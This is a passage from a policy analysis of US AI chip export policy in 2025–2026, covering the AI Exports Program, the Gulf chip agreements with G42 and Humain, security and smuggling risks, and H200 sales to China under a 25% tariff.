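On November 30, 2026, two weeks after the designations, Commerce opened a second route, for what it calls on-demand consortia. Companies form such a consortium for a specific foreign deal and need to supply only the layers the deal requires. A hospital system that already has a data center could buy models, security and applications without buying American hardware.

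This change is sensible because few buyers start with nothing, but it fits awkwardly with the executive order, which required proposals to include the full stack. Because the buyer is known, the change also lets Commerce check who will own the system, where it will be and who will use it before deciding whether to help. Officials could ask the buyer for security commitments at that stage, even if the sale needs no license.

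By early December 2026, less than three weeks after the designations, the program had produced no known export contracts. The largest AI export announcement in that period was for a deal outside the program's packages. In late November, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed with the Qatari government to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The department called this an "SI Partnership", and it resembles the earlier agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia more than it does a consortium selling a package.

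### Pax Silica

The State Department has its own initiative, Pax Silica, through which the United States works with partner countries on the AI supply chain. The exports program is meant to find buyers, while Pax Silica also covers the materials and components that go into AI systems. The two are connected because even an American package depends on chips and parts from abroad.

At the US Institute of Peace in June 2026, American officials announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The under secretary of state for economic affairs also promoted a shared international commitment on the future of AI there. In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). Faster trade in materials may help manufacturers,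 but it does not determine what a country must do to receive the finished chips.

### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

While companies were still preparing their applications, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the program as economic statecraft and warned against using it to approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. If Microsoft was already going to sell its cloud services to a foreign ministry, a government endorsement would add little to American influence there. It could still cost public money, and the administration could count the sale as a success for the program.

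The first designations give some support to this worry. Microsoft and IBM had been selling to governments around the world for decades, and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Commerce could also promote exports without the program. In November 2025, while the ITA was still collecting comments, the department announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia.

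Commerce partly addressed this in its call for proposals. Applicants must identify their foreign competitors in each target market, and their case is stronger where demand is proven and where American help could influence a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. This is close to the test Winter-Levy and Tawil want, but Commerce made it an advantage rather than a requirement. Commerce can designate a package for any foreign market if it finds that doing so serves the national interest.

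A package can also fail for lack of demand. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program*, a think tank report published a month before the call for proposals, cites a reportedly stalled plan by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 to build a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya. It recommends that Commerce look for evidence of lasting demand at the scale of each project, and that companies offer smaller systems where they make more sense. It also recommends giving priority, where necessary, to packages that address buyers' concerns about sovereignty and data privacy, for example by locating the infrastructure in the buyer's country. Commerce took up part of this advice by favoring markets with proven demand, but it left letters from buyers optional.

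William Kimmitt, the under secretary who runs the ITA, argues that the program will support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds the lock-in argument, citing Nvidia's CUDA software. On this view, even a sale that would have happened anyway is worth supporting if the support makes it happen sooner or include more American layers. For example, a ministry that would have bought only its chips from American companies might also take an American model and security software.

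That seems the best argument for packages over ordinary export promotion. Commerce could test it by recording what each buyer planned to purchase before American officials got involved and what it eventually bought. Smaller companies may gain more than the largest ones, since they have fewer contacts in foreign governments and less experience with export licenses. But each additional designation makes priority treatment less valuable, because if most large American AI exporters join a consortium, few other applications will be left for BIS to process after theirs.

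Contests with Chinese suppliers will provide the clearest evidence of the program's effect. An on-demand consortium could compete for projects like the ones Huawei was pursuing in Egypt and Malaysia, offering only the layers the buyer wants. If the buyer chose the American offer because of help with financing or a faster license, the program would have won a sale the companies might otherwise have lost.

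## The chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

President Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the same week that BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework. The end of enforcement let Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both in the framework's middle group, bargain directly with Washington. Each country wanted large numbers of Nvidia's best chips for a national AI company, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in Abu Dhabi, and promised to invest in the United States and protect American technology.

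Officials have publicly described the investment promises but said little about the security terms. Outsiders have had to rely on official summaries, company statements, anonymous sources and one binding rule, which BIS published in July 2026.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and matching investment

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest AI campus outside the United States. American cloud companies could use it to serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE.

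G42 leads the project. Its owners include Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, according to a Reuters story in Malay Mail (2025). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. US officials had long worried about the company's ties to China. Under the Biden administration, G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. Bloomberg reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) that some Pentagon officials still doubted G42 would break with China entirely.

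The two governments also signed the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The US Department of Commerce's summary of the agreement, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, says that the campus would meet "robust US security standards", which it does not list, and that a working group would start within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE promised to "invest in, build, or finance" data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, as part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge it had made in March. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion.

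The matching promise is a commercial condition, and potentially a very large one, since a finished campus would require 5 gigawatts of Emirati-backed data centers in the United States. But the wording is loose, and if financing counts, the UAE might meet part of its obligation by investing in projects that American companies would have built anyway.

The UAE also wanted to make these investments. The governments agreed to streamline the process for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, where a federal committee screens foreign purchases for security risks. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says the July 2026 rule could also exempt the UAE government from some mandatory filings with that committee.

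It is less clear who would run the campus. The Commerce Department said in its release on the unveiling that G42 would build the campus and several US companies would be partners in operating it. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers and sell "American-managed cloud services" in the region. The difference matters for security because the operator decides who can use the chips and sees what users do with them.

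### The reported 500,000 chips a year

The White House and the Commerce Department announced the agreement without saying how many chips the UAE could buy. The best-known figure comes from two anonymous sources who described a draft to Reuters that week. They said the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, at least through 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 20%, or 100,000 a year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest for data centers in the UAE. The draft also required G42 to build a similar facility in the United States for every one it built in the UAE.

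One source said a working group would decide later which chips counted as advanced and what the security requirements would be. If so, the negotiators had agreed on the number of chips before they agreed on how to protect them. The sources also warned that the terms could change, and one said opposition inside the US government was growing.

The figure of 500,000 chips a year fits the size of the campus. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, estimated that 5 gigawatts would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. That is five years' supply at the annual figure.

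According to Bloomberg's sources, G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the framework would have let it buy. That comparison assumes BIS would have approved G42 as a national validated end user, which would have allowed it about 320,000 H100s in the country by 2027. Ordinary licenses would have limited the whole UAE to 50,000, and G42's share is 20 to 30 times that. Validated status would also have required G42 to meet the framework's security standards, so it matters what G42 had to promise for its larger allocation.

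### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia made $600 billion in commitments in May 2025, including deals to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The formal AI agreements followed in November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. The first was a memorandum that would give the kingdom access to American AI systems while protecting those systems from adversaries. The White House had no details to provide when the news site Nextgov asked for them.

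The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025) quotes the State Department's description, which mentions chip supplies, AI infrastructure and "expanding high-value investments". Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) adds that the two countries want to use the kingdom's land, energy and location to build clusters for regional and global customers. The crown prince also raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion.

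Humain's role in this plan is similar to G42's in the UAE's. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund backs the company, which hopes to export AI services worldwide. During the visit, Humain announced that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. It also announced a joint venture with AMD and the networking company Cisco to build up to 1 gigawatt of AI infrastructure by 2030. These were still business plans, and Humain needed export licenses for any advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia.

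### What 35,000 GB300s amount to

BIS issued the first reported licenses under the UAE agreement later in 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. TechInformed, citing Reuters and Bloomberg, reports that the UAE had first committed to a "reciprocal investment amount" in the United States. Officials seem to have used the licenses to secure the promised investment, which gives that promise a clearer means of enforcement than most.

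On November 19, 2025, the US Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s). The limit applies to computing power, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), so the companies could presumably buy a larger number of weaker chips.

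The unit is ambiguous. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that joins one central processor to two Blackwell Ultra AI chips, but the department's wording suggests that it was counting single chips. Each AI chip can perform about 7,500 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 4-bit numbers, its highest-scoring format under the US rules. Its total processing performance is therefore:

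TPP = 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000

| Meaning of one "GB300" | TPP for each company | Equivalent in H100s | Compared with the 790 million TPP country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI chip | 2.1 billion | 133,000 | 2.7 times |
| A module with two AI chips | 4.2 billion | 266,000 | 5.3 times |

TPP somewhat overstates the gap between the two generations, because the H100 cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers and much AI training uses longer ones. With 8-bit numbers, a Blackwell Ultra chip has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so 35,000 of them would equal roughly 89,000 H100s.

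Either way, each company could buy far more than the framework would have allowed its whole country through ordinary licenses. But the framework had a much larger allowance for a national validated end user, which was 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 4.27 billion at the end of 2026. If one GB300 means one chip, G42's approval was a third above the 2025 allowance and half the 2026 one. The quantities in the Trump administration's first announced approvals for G42 and Humain were therefore not radically different from what Biden's officials had been prepared to accept. They were also small compared with the companies' plans. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that 1 gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 7% of the first phase in Abu Dhabi.

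The approvals allowed the companies to buy chips, but the department did not commit to publishing deliveries. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, wrote that the company had received "the full export control approvals", and G42 called the decision a "pivotal transition from planning to deployment", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute was still asking the department to define the time between approval and delivery, because chips lose much of their value if delivery takes months and a newer generation comes out in the meantime.

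G42 said the approval would speed up work on Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster it is building on the campus with OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. G42 was still building the cluster in July 2026, when *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026), in the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio*, described the project as the largest computing center outside the United States.

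### License-free access from July 2026

Eight months after the approvals, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the main buyers in the UAE. It moved the country out of the group with missile technology concerns and into a favored one. Under the rules BIS was then enforcing, that would have ended the license requirement for nearly every buyer in the UAE, so BIS wrote a special provision to keep it and exempted only approved recipients. The Federal Register lists them:

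- **UAE government agencies**, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- **G42 and its cloud company Core42**, until April 6, 2027.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries**: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The rule sets no limit on how many chips the listed companies can receive and contains no security standard for the data centers. Controls on military and weapons uses still apply, as do the penalties for helping someone else break the rules. Other companies can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense and Energy, which can normally review applications to export AI chips.

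The American companies can also use a license exception to import sensitive equipment for their data centers, such as thermal imaging cameras. G42 and Core42 cannot, so G42 may need a license for the cameras that guard its GB300s, even though it can import any number of GB300s without one.

To stay on the list after April 6, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could mean registering in the United States, moving headquarters there or selling a majority to American owners. *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, cites the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Registration alone would make it easier to take G42 to court in the United States, but it would leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge.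 Without a definition, it is unclear whether the requirement is a security condition or mainly a way to make a profitable company American.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the change by citing the military partnership, the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and its help in Operation Epic Fury. The operation was the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). BIS also said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

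In one of the rule's economic arguments, BIS valued the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. This is puzzling because the White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023. BIS may have included pledges, or holdings of shares and bonds. If it counted pledges, it was rewarding the UAE partly for money it had not yet invested.

BIS did not give Saudi Arabia the same treatment, so Humain still needed licenses. But Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template if other Gulf states get similar access. Four days after the rule took effect, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the AI Diffusion Framework and would focus on other rules.

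| Term | Evidence for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Commerce Department releases, May 2025 | Announced; first phase under construction |
| US data centers to match those in the UAE | White House summary, May 2025; BIS statement, July 2026 | Promised by the UAE; detailed terms not in the official summaries |
| 500,000 chips a year, 20% of them for G42 | Anonymous sources quoted by Reuters and Bloomberg | Draft terms |
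| Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain | Commerce Department statement, November 2025 | Licensed; detailed conditions not in the statement |
| License-free chips for approved recipients in the UAE | Federal Register, July 2026 | Binding rule |

### The "rigorous security and reporting requirements"

The November 2025 approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Commerce Department said that BIS was discussing the requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance. It did not list them in the announcement or say what would happen if a company breached them. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, called this a "vague mandate" and asked the department to publish standards for physical security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks to restricted countries.

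G42 has published more than the Commerce Department has. It runs the chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. In November 2025, G42 said this environment had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines.

 The main controls, as G42 describes them, are:

- checks on the location and physical control of the chips;
- limits on who can enter the site or log in, with screening of staff;
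- continuous monitoring and logging;
- separation of regulated computing from the company's other systems.

G42 says that these controls follow the "principles" of Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls. A company can follow those principles without anyone certifying the result, so this is a weaker commitment than meeting FedRAMP High, which the framework would have required. FedRAMP High draws on the same catalog but specifies which controls a data center needs and has an outside assessor test them.

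G42 also plans a cryptographic system to track how its clusters are used. If the system records every job in a form that nobody can alter, an inspector could compare the records with the chips' capacity to look for unrecorded work. That would go beyond anything in the framework. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promotes Pax Silica, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. But G42 announced the system as an intention, and its value would depend on whether US officials could examine the raw records or only G42's summaries.

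BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. The officer also has to watch the rest of the country's trade in sensitive goods, and the UAE is one of the world's main shipping hubs. Neither the Commerce Department's statement nor G42's description mentions an independent assessor.

BIS could still punish a breach by taking G42 off the approved list or letting its approval lapse, in addition to the usual fines and license revocations. G42 is easier to punish than many foreign buyers because it has AI infrastructure in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York, which American courts can reach. Each matching data center it builds in the United States will give it more to lose. The investment promise may therefore do more for security than its purpose suggests, provided US officials are willing to penalize a close ally's national security adviser.

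### Smuggling

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought officials could easily deal with chip diversion through a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach. In May 2025, he wrote that AI hardware was not like diamonds in a briefcase (The National, 2025). Two months later, he described server racks about 2.4 meters tall that weigh 1,600 kilograms, and said the United States only had to send someone to "count the racks" to verify that they were still there (The National, 2025).

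He has a point about the first deliveries. One of Nvidia's standard GB300 racks holds 72 AI chips, so 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. A gigawatt would take about 7,000 racks and the finished campus about 35,000 racks. Counting those would be more work but still possible.

Checking serial numbers would reveal whether someone had removed a few trays of chips from a rack, which counting racks would miss. An inspector also needs to know how many racks there should be. BIS has the approved quantity and purchase orders for licensed chips, but for chips that arrive without a license, it would have to work out the total from customs filings or G42's own reports. Still, G42 would be risking its whole supply for a small number of chips, and a large theft would be hard to hide. Smuggling seems the easiest of the Gulf risks to control, if officials carry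 out the inspections.

### Remote use by Chinese companies

Hawkins and colleagues reported in May 2025 that critics of China in Washington feared Chinese companies could rent server racks without needing to move them. They also reported that it was unclear whether the administration would bar UAE data centers from training Chinese AI models. Mattone describes the same fear after the July 2026 rule.

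The US and UAE governments promised to improve "Know-Your-Customer protocols", meaning checks on who rents the chips. They also said the campus's computing power was for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". That restricts who can sell access, but not necessarily who can buy it. The announcement did not list the nationalities or uses that a provider would have to refuse.

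The July 2026 rule requires every end user of the chips to be on the approved list, but a cloud customer who never receives a chip probably does not count as an end user, because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. Until the remote access rule of November 2026, BIS therefore had to rely mainly on its controls on military and weapons uses and on any private terms it had agreed with G42.

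The reported split of the chips reduces the risk, because the American companies that would own 80% of them must answer to US authorities for their customers. G42's 20% would still be a great deal of computing power. Counting racks does not show who is using it, so the security of that part of the agreement depends on customer records that only G42 and, perhaps, BIS can see.

### Theft of model weights

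OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE. If it runs its models there, it will have to store their weights on the servers. BIS was no longer enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework's export control on weights or its limits on outgoing data.

G42's description of its security system does not mention model weights, but the system's access limits, staff screening and logs would make stealing them harder. The government catalog that the description cites includes controls on data leaving a network. American developers also have strong commercial reasons to protect their models wherever they run them. They can encrypt the weights, keep their own staff in charge of the servers and keep their most advanced models in the United States.

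These measures work best against outsiders and dishonest employees. They offer less assurance against the host government, whose national security adviser also chairs the company building the site. A standard for protecting model weights would normally have to consider theft by the host government, although none of the reports on the agreement suggests that the UAE plans to steal anything. Staff screening by G42 would not address this risk. An American operator makes the most difference against it, so it is unfortunate that the Commerce Department described the operating arrangements in two ways.

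### Attack on the data centers

The campus lies across the Gulf from Iran, and the UAE sided with the United States in the 2026 conflict. BIS wrote that the UAE had "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presents the easier access to chips as a reward for its military help. The alliance also gives Iran a reason to attack the sites that house the chips.

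An attack would destroy expensive hardware and interrupt services for everyone who relied on it, but unlike the other risks, it would not give China any chips or weights. The danger grows with the size of the campus, because 5 gigawatts of data centers on 10 square miles would be hard to hide and take years to replace. Guards, cameras and staff screening cannot stop missiles, but the UAE has American air defenses, including the THAAD system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which its ambassador mentioned in a Fox News article defending the agreement.

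American companies can limit the damage by using the campus only for work they can move elsewhere at short notice. The matching data centers would also help, if the UAE builds them and they have spare capacity. The risk is a good reason to serve regional customers from the Gulf and keep the most important training runs in the United States, though the published summaries include no such requirement.

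### Objections and replies

Members of both parties in Congress were among the earliest critics. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before more agreements went ahead. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warned that the UAE deal "could undermine building the AI future in America". Lutnick dismissed such concerns as without merit.

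The administration's best reply to Schumer is the matching promise, under which the United States should gain at least as much capacity as the UAE. The National quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as saying that the company would keep matching in the United States what it built at home. Whether this keeps AI development from moving abroad depends on whether Emirati money pays for American data centers that nobody else would have built. If it does, both countries gain capacity. If it replaces other investors' money, the United States gains little, while the Abu Dhabi campus still adds capacity in the UAE. The official summaries do not specify how anyone will measure this, or whether the American data centers must be ready first.

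Supporters also see scale as an advantage. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by adding capacity overseas as well as at home. He argues that the Gulf sites would give American companies a secure base for serving Asia and Africa. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, discusses both the geopolitical benefits and the security risks of the Gulf deals.

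Soliman's support makes his complaint about secrecy harder to dismiss. It is reasonable to keep guard schedules and network defenses secret, since they would help an attacker. But BIS published the framework's security requirements without revealing any site's defenses, and it could have done the same for the Gulf. Other buyers would then have known what to expect, as Soliman wanted, and Congress could have judged whether the requirements were rigorous.

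The UAE's defenders often answer these doubts by pointing to its record. Its ambassador wrote that the country had used advanced American weapons for over 25 years and gained access to civilian nuclear technology under the "strict safeguards" of a 2009 agreement. The nuclear comparison partly weakens his case, because that agreement is public and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects the UAE's nuclear facilities. The chip agreements would be much easier to trust if they also had a published text and an inspector independent of both governments.

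Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July 2026 rule "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). It might, if license-free access encourages companies to build systems like G42's to qualify for the list. Morgan Lewis thinks such systems will probably shape what US officials expect of other companies in the region. But BIS promised only to consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", so applicants have no published standard to meet.

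### MGX and the Trump family's stablecoin

BIS also said that it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, for exports of chips and servers to the UAE. This attracted attention because MGX had earlier invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid with USD1, a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with President Trump's family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC story, describes the connection.

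USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer typically invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. By paying in USD1, an Emirati state-backed company could therefore bring substantial income to a business linked to the president's family while his administration was deciding how many chips the UAE could have.

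Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks. The overlap creates a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the payment influenced BIS. The administration had other reasons to favor the UAE, including the country's help against Iran and its promised investments. It also gave G42 and eight American companies better terms than it gave MGX. As Morgan Lewis points out, MGX must still apply for licenses, and officials can attach conditions to them.

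BIS explained why it was favoring the UAE as a whole but gave no reason for singling out MGX. Because the terms are private and decisions are made case by case, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sound approval from a favor. A published standard would have let them check whether MGX qualified on the same terms as everyone else.

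## Chip sales to China with payments to the US government

The Trump administration asked the Gulf states for investment and asked companies selling AI chips to China for a share of the revenue from those sales. The share was 15% for Nvidia's H20, a chip weak enough to fall outside the 2023 limits, and later 25% for the much more powerful H200. BIS also set detailed security conditions for the H200.

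### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip limits in 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,370, less than a sixth of the H100's, but its fast memory makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it still needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration promised to grant licenses. In August President Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its revenue from the sales and settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip.

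Nvidia told investors that month that officials expected to receive 15% or more, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025. Even if all of those sales had been to China, a 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

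The H200, which President Trump offered on December 8, 2025, has almost seven times the H20's TPP. He left out the newer Blackwell chips.

### What an exporter must show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exporters who certify that they meet the conditions below. The bureau can still refuse an application that meets all of them.

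| Subject | What the exporter must show | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second; already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule | Exporter |
| American supply | No delay to any US customer's order for advanced chips; no diversion of factory capacity needed for US customers | Exporter |
| Volume | Exports of the product to China and Macau total no more than 50% of the computing power shipped to US customers | Exporter's sales figures |
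| Use | No military, weapons or blacklisted users, including through remote access | Exporter and buyer |
| Customer screening | A description of the buyer's procedures and a list of remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places | Buyer |
| Cloud services | No transfer of model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users; no access to the resulting models for prohibited users | Buyer |
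| Site | A description of the buyer's physical security | Buyer |
| Testing | Confirmation of the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves the United States | Independent US laboratory |

The performance limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. They easily allow the H200 but exclude Blackwell chips.

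The volume limit is looser than it sounds, because BIS counts every unit of the product shipped to American customers since it first went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s in the United States, it could send 500,000 to China. Their combined computing power would equal more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. BIS also appears to count each product separately, so the H100 would have its own allowance. But the formula would not allow exports of another chip like the H20, because a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales.

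The supply condition is potentially much stricter because it covers orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the model going to China. Nvidia could easily certify compliance for H200s already in a warehouse. Certifying it for new ones would be harder, since they use factory capacity and memory that could go into chips for American buyers. The condition protects American customers more than it prevents misuse, though BIS also wants to keep China's computing capacity from overtaking that of the United States.

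The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The laboratory does not examine the buyer, and most of the remaining security conditions rely on what the buyer tells the exporter.

BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but its rule contains no schedule for inspections or reports after delivery. Inspecting a data center in China would require Beijing's cooperation. The screening condition requires a Chinese cloud company to refuse service to China's military.

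Read literally, the condition on model weights could prevent Alibaba, which rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of its models, from releasing a model it trained on H200s. BIS does not explain whether publication counts as a transfer to undisclosed users. It also does not require the developer to test the model for dangerous capabilities, so the condition controls access to the weights rather than the model's safety.

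The conditions have these weaknesses, but they are public, so outsiders know more about what the US government requires of buyers in China than of those in Abu Dhabi.

### How the government collects the 25%

The government collects its share through a tariff, which President Trump imposed the day before BIS's rule took effect. The rule does not mention a payment.

The payment arrangement works because BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. Shipments straight from a Taiwanese factory to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to import the chips into the United States first. The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as applying to certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *additional tariff imposed on imports of some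 semiconductors* lists exemptions for chips going to American data centers and for repairs. The proclamation defines the covered chips by their performance, but the White House's fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*.

A company that imports goods and then exports them can normally get nearly all of the duty back, under a procedure called drawback. The chips would have qualified once they left for China, but the proclamation rules out such refunds, according to *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* by Livingston International, a customs broker. BIS also requires the laboratory to test the chips in US "customs territory". That excludes foreign-trade zones, where companies can handle imported goods without paying duty, so the requirement seems to close one way around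 the tariff.

On a shipment with a customs value of $100 million, the importer would owe $25 million. This differs slightly from a share of revenue, because the price in China may be higher or lower than the value declared at the American border.

### Can the government charge for a license?

The 15% arrangement for the H20 had two legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. A payment that a company must make to get a license looks very much like a fee for the license, even if defenders could say that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay voluntarily.

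The tariff is easier to defend. Customs officers collect it when the chips arrive, whatever BIS later decides about the license, and BIS charges nothing for the license application. The tariff's legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) records that the commerce secretary reported the required investigation to the president on December 22, 2025. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the same section allows fees on imported oil.

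The comparison with oil importers is difficult because they were selling to Americans. A tariff usually protects domestic producers from imports, but this one exempts chips for use in American data centers and taxes chips headed abroad. The president had also announced the 25% share two weeks before he received the investigation's findings. A court might see the tariff and the BIS rule together as an export tax, which Congress cannot authorize either. The outcome is hard to predict, partly because the companies best placed to sue depend on BIS for licenses.

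The payments also face an objection of principle that would remain even if the courts upheld the tariff. Paying the US Treasury does not make a dangerous sale of H200s to a Chinese company any safer, and if the sale is already safe, the government has no security reason to demand the money. The payment also gives Washington a financial interest in larger sales, which the volume limit is meant to prevent. An official who refused a doubtful buyer would be giving up revenue.

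### What reached China

For months, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In July 2026, BIS was licensing a wider group of buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. The US and Chinese governments were both scrutinizing the sales.

Chinese buyers needed Beijing's approval as well as a US license. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August Beijing let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses granted case by case. It says each company's US license allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the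 electricity to run them.

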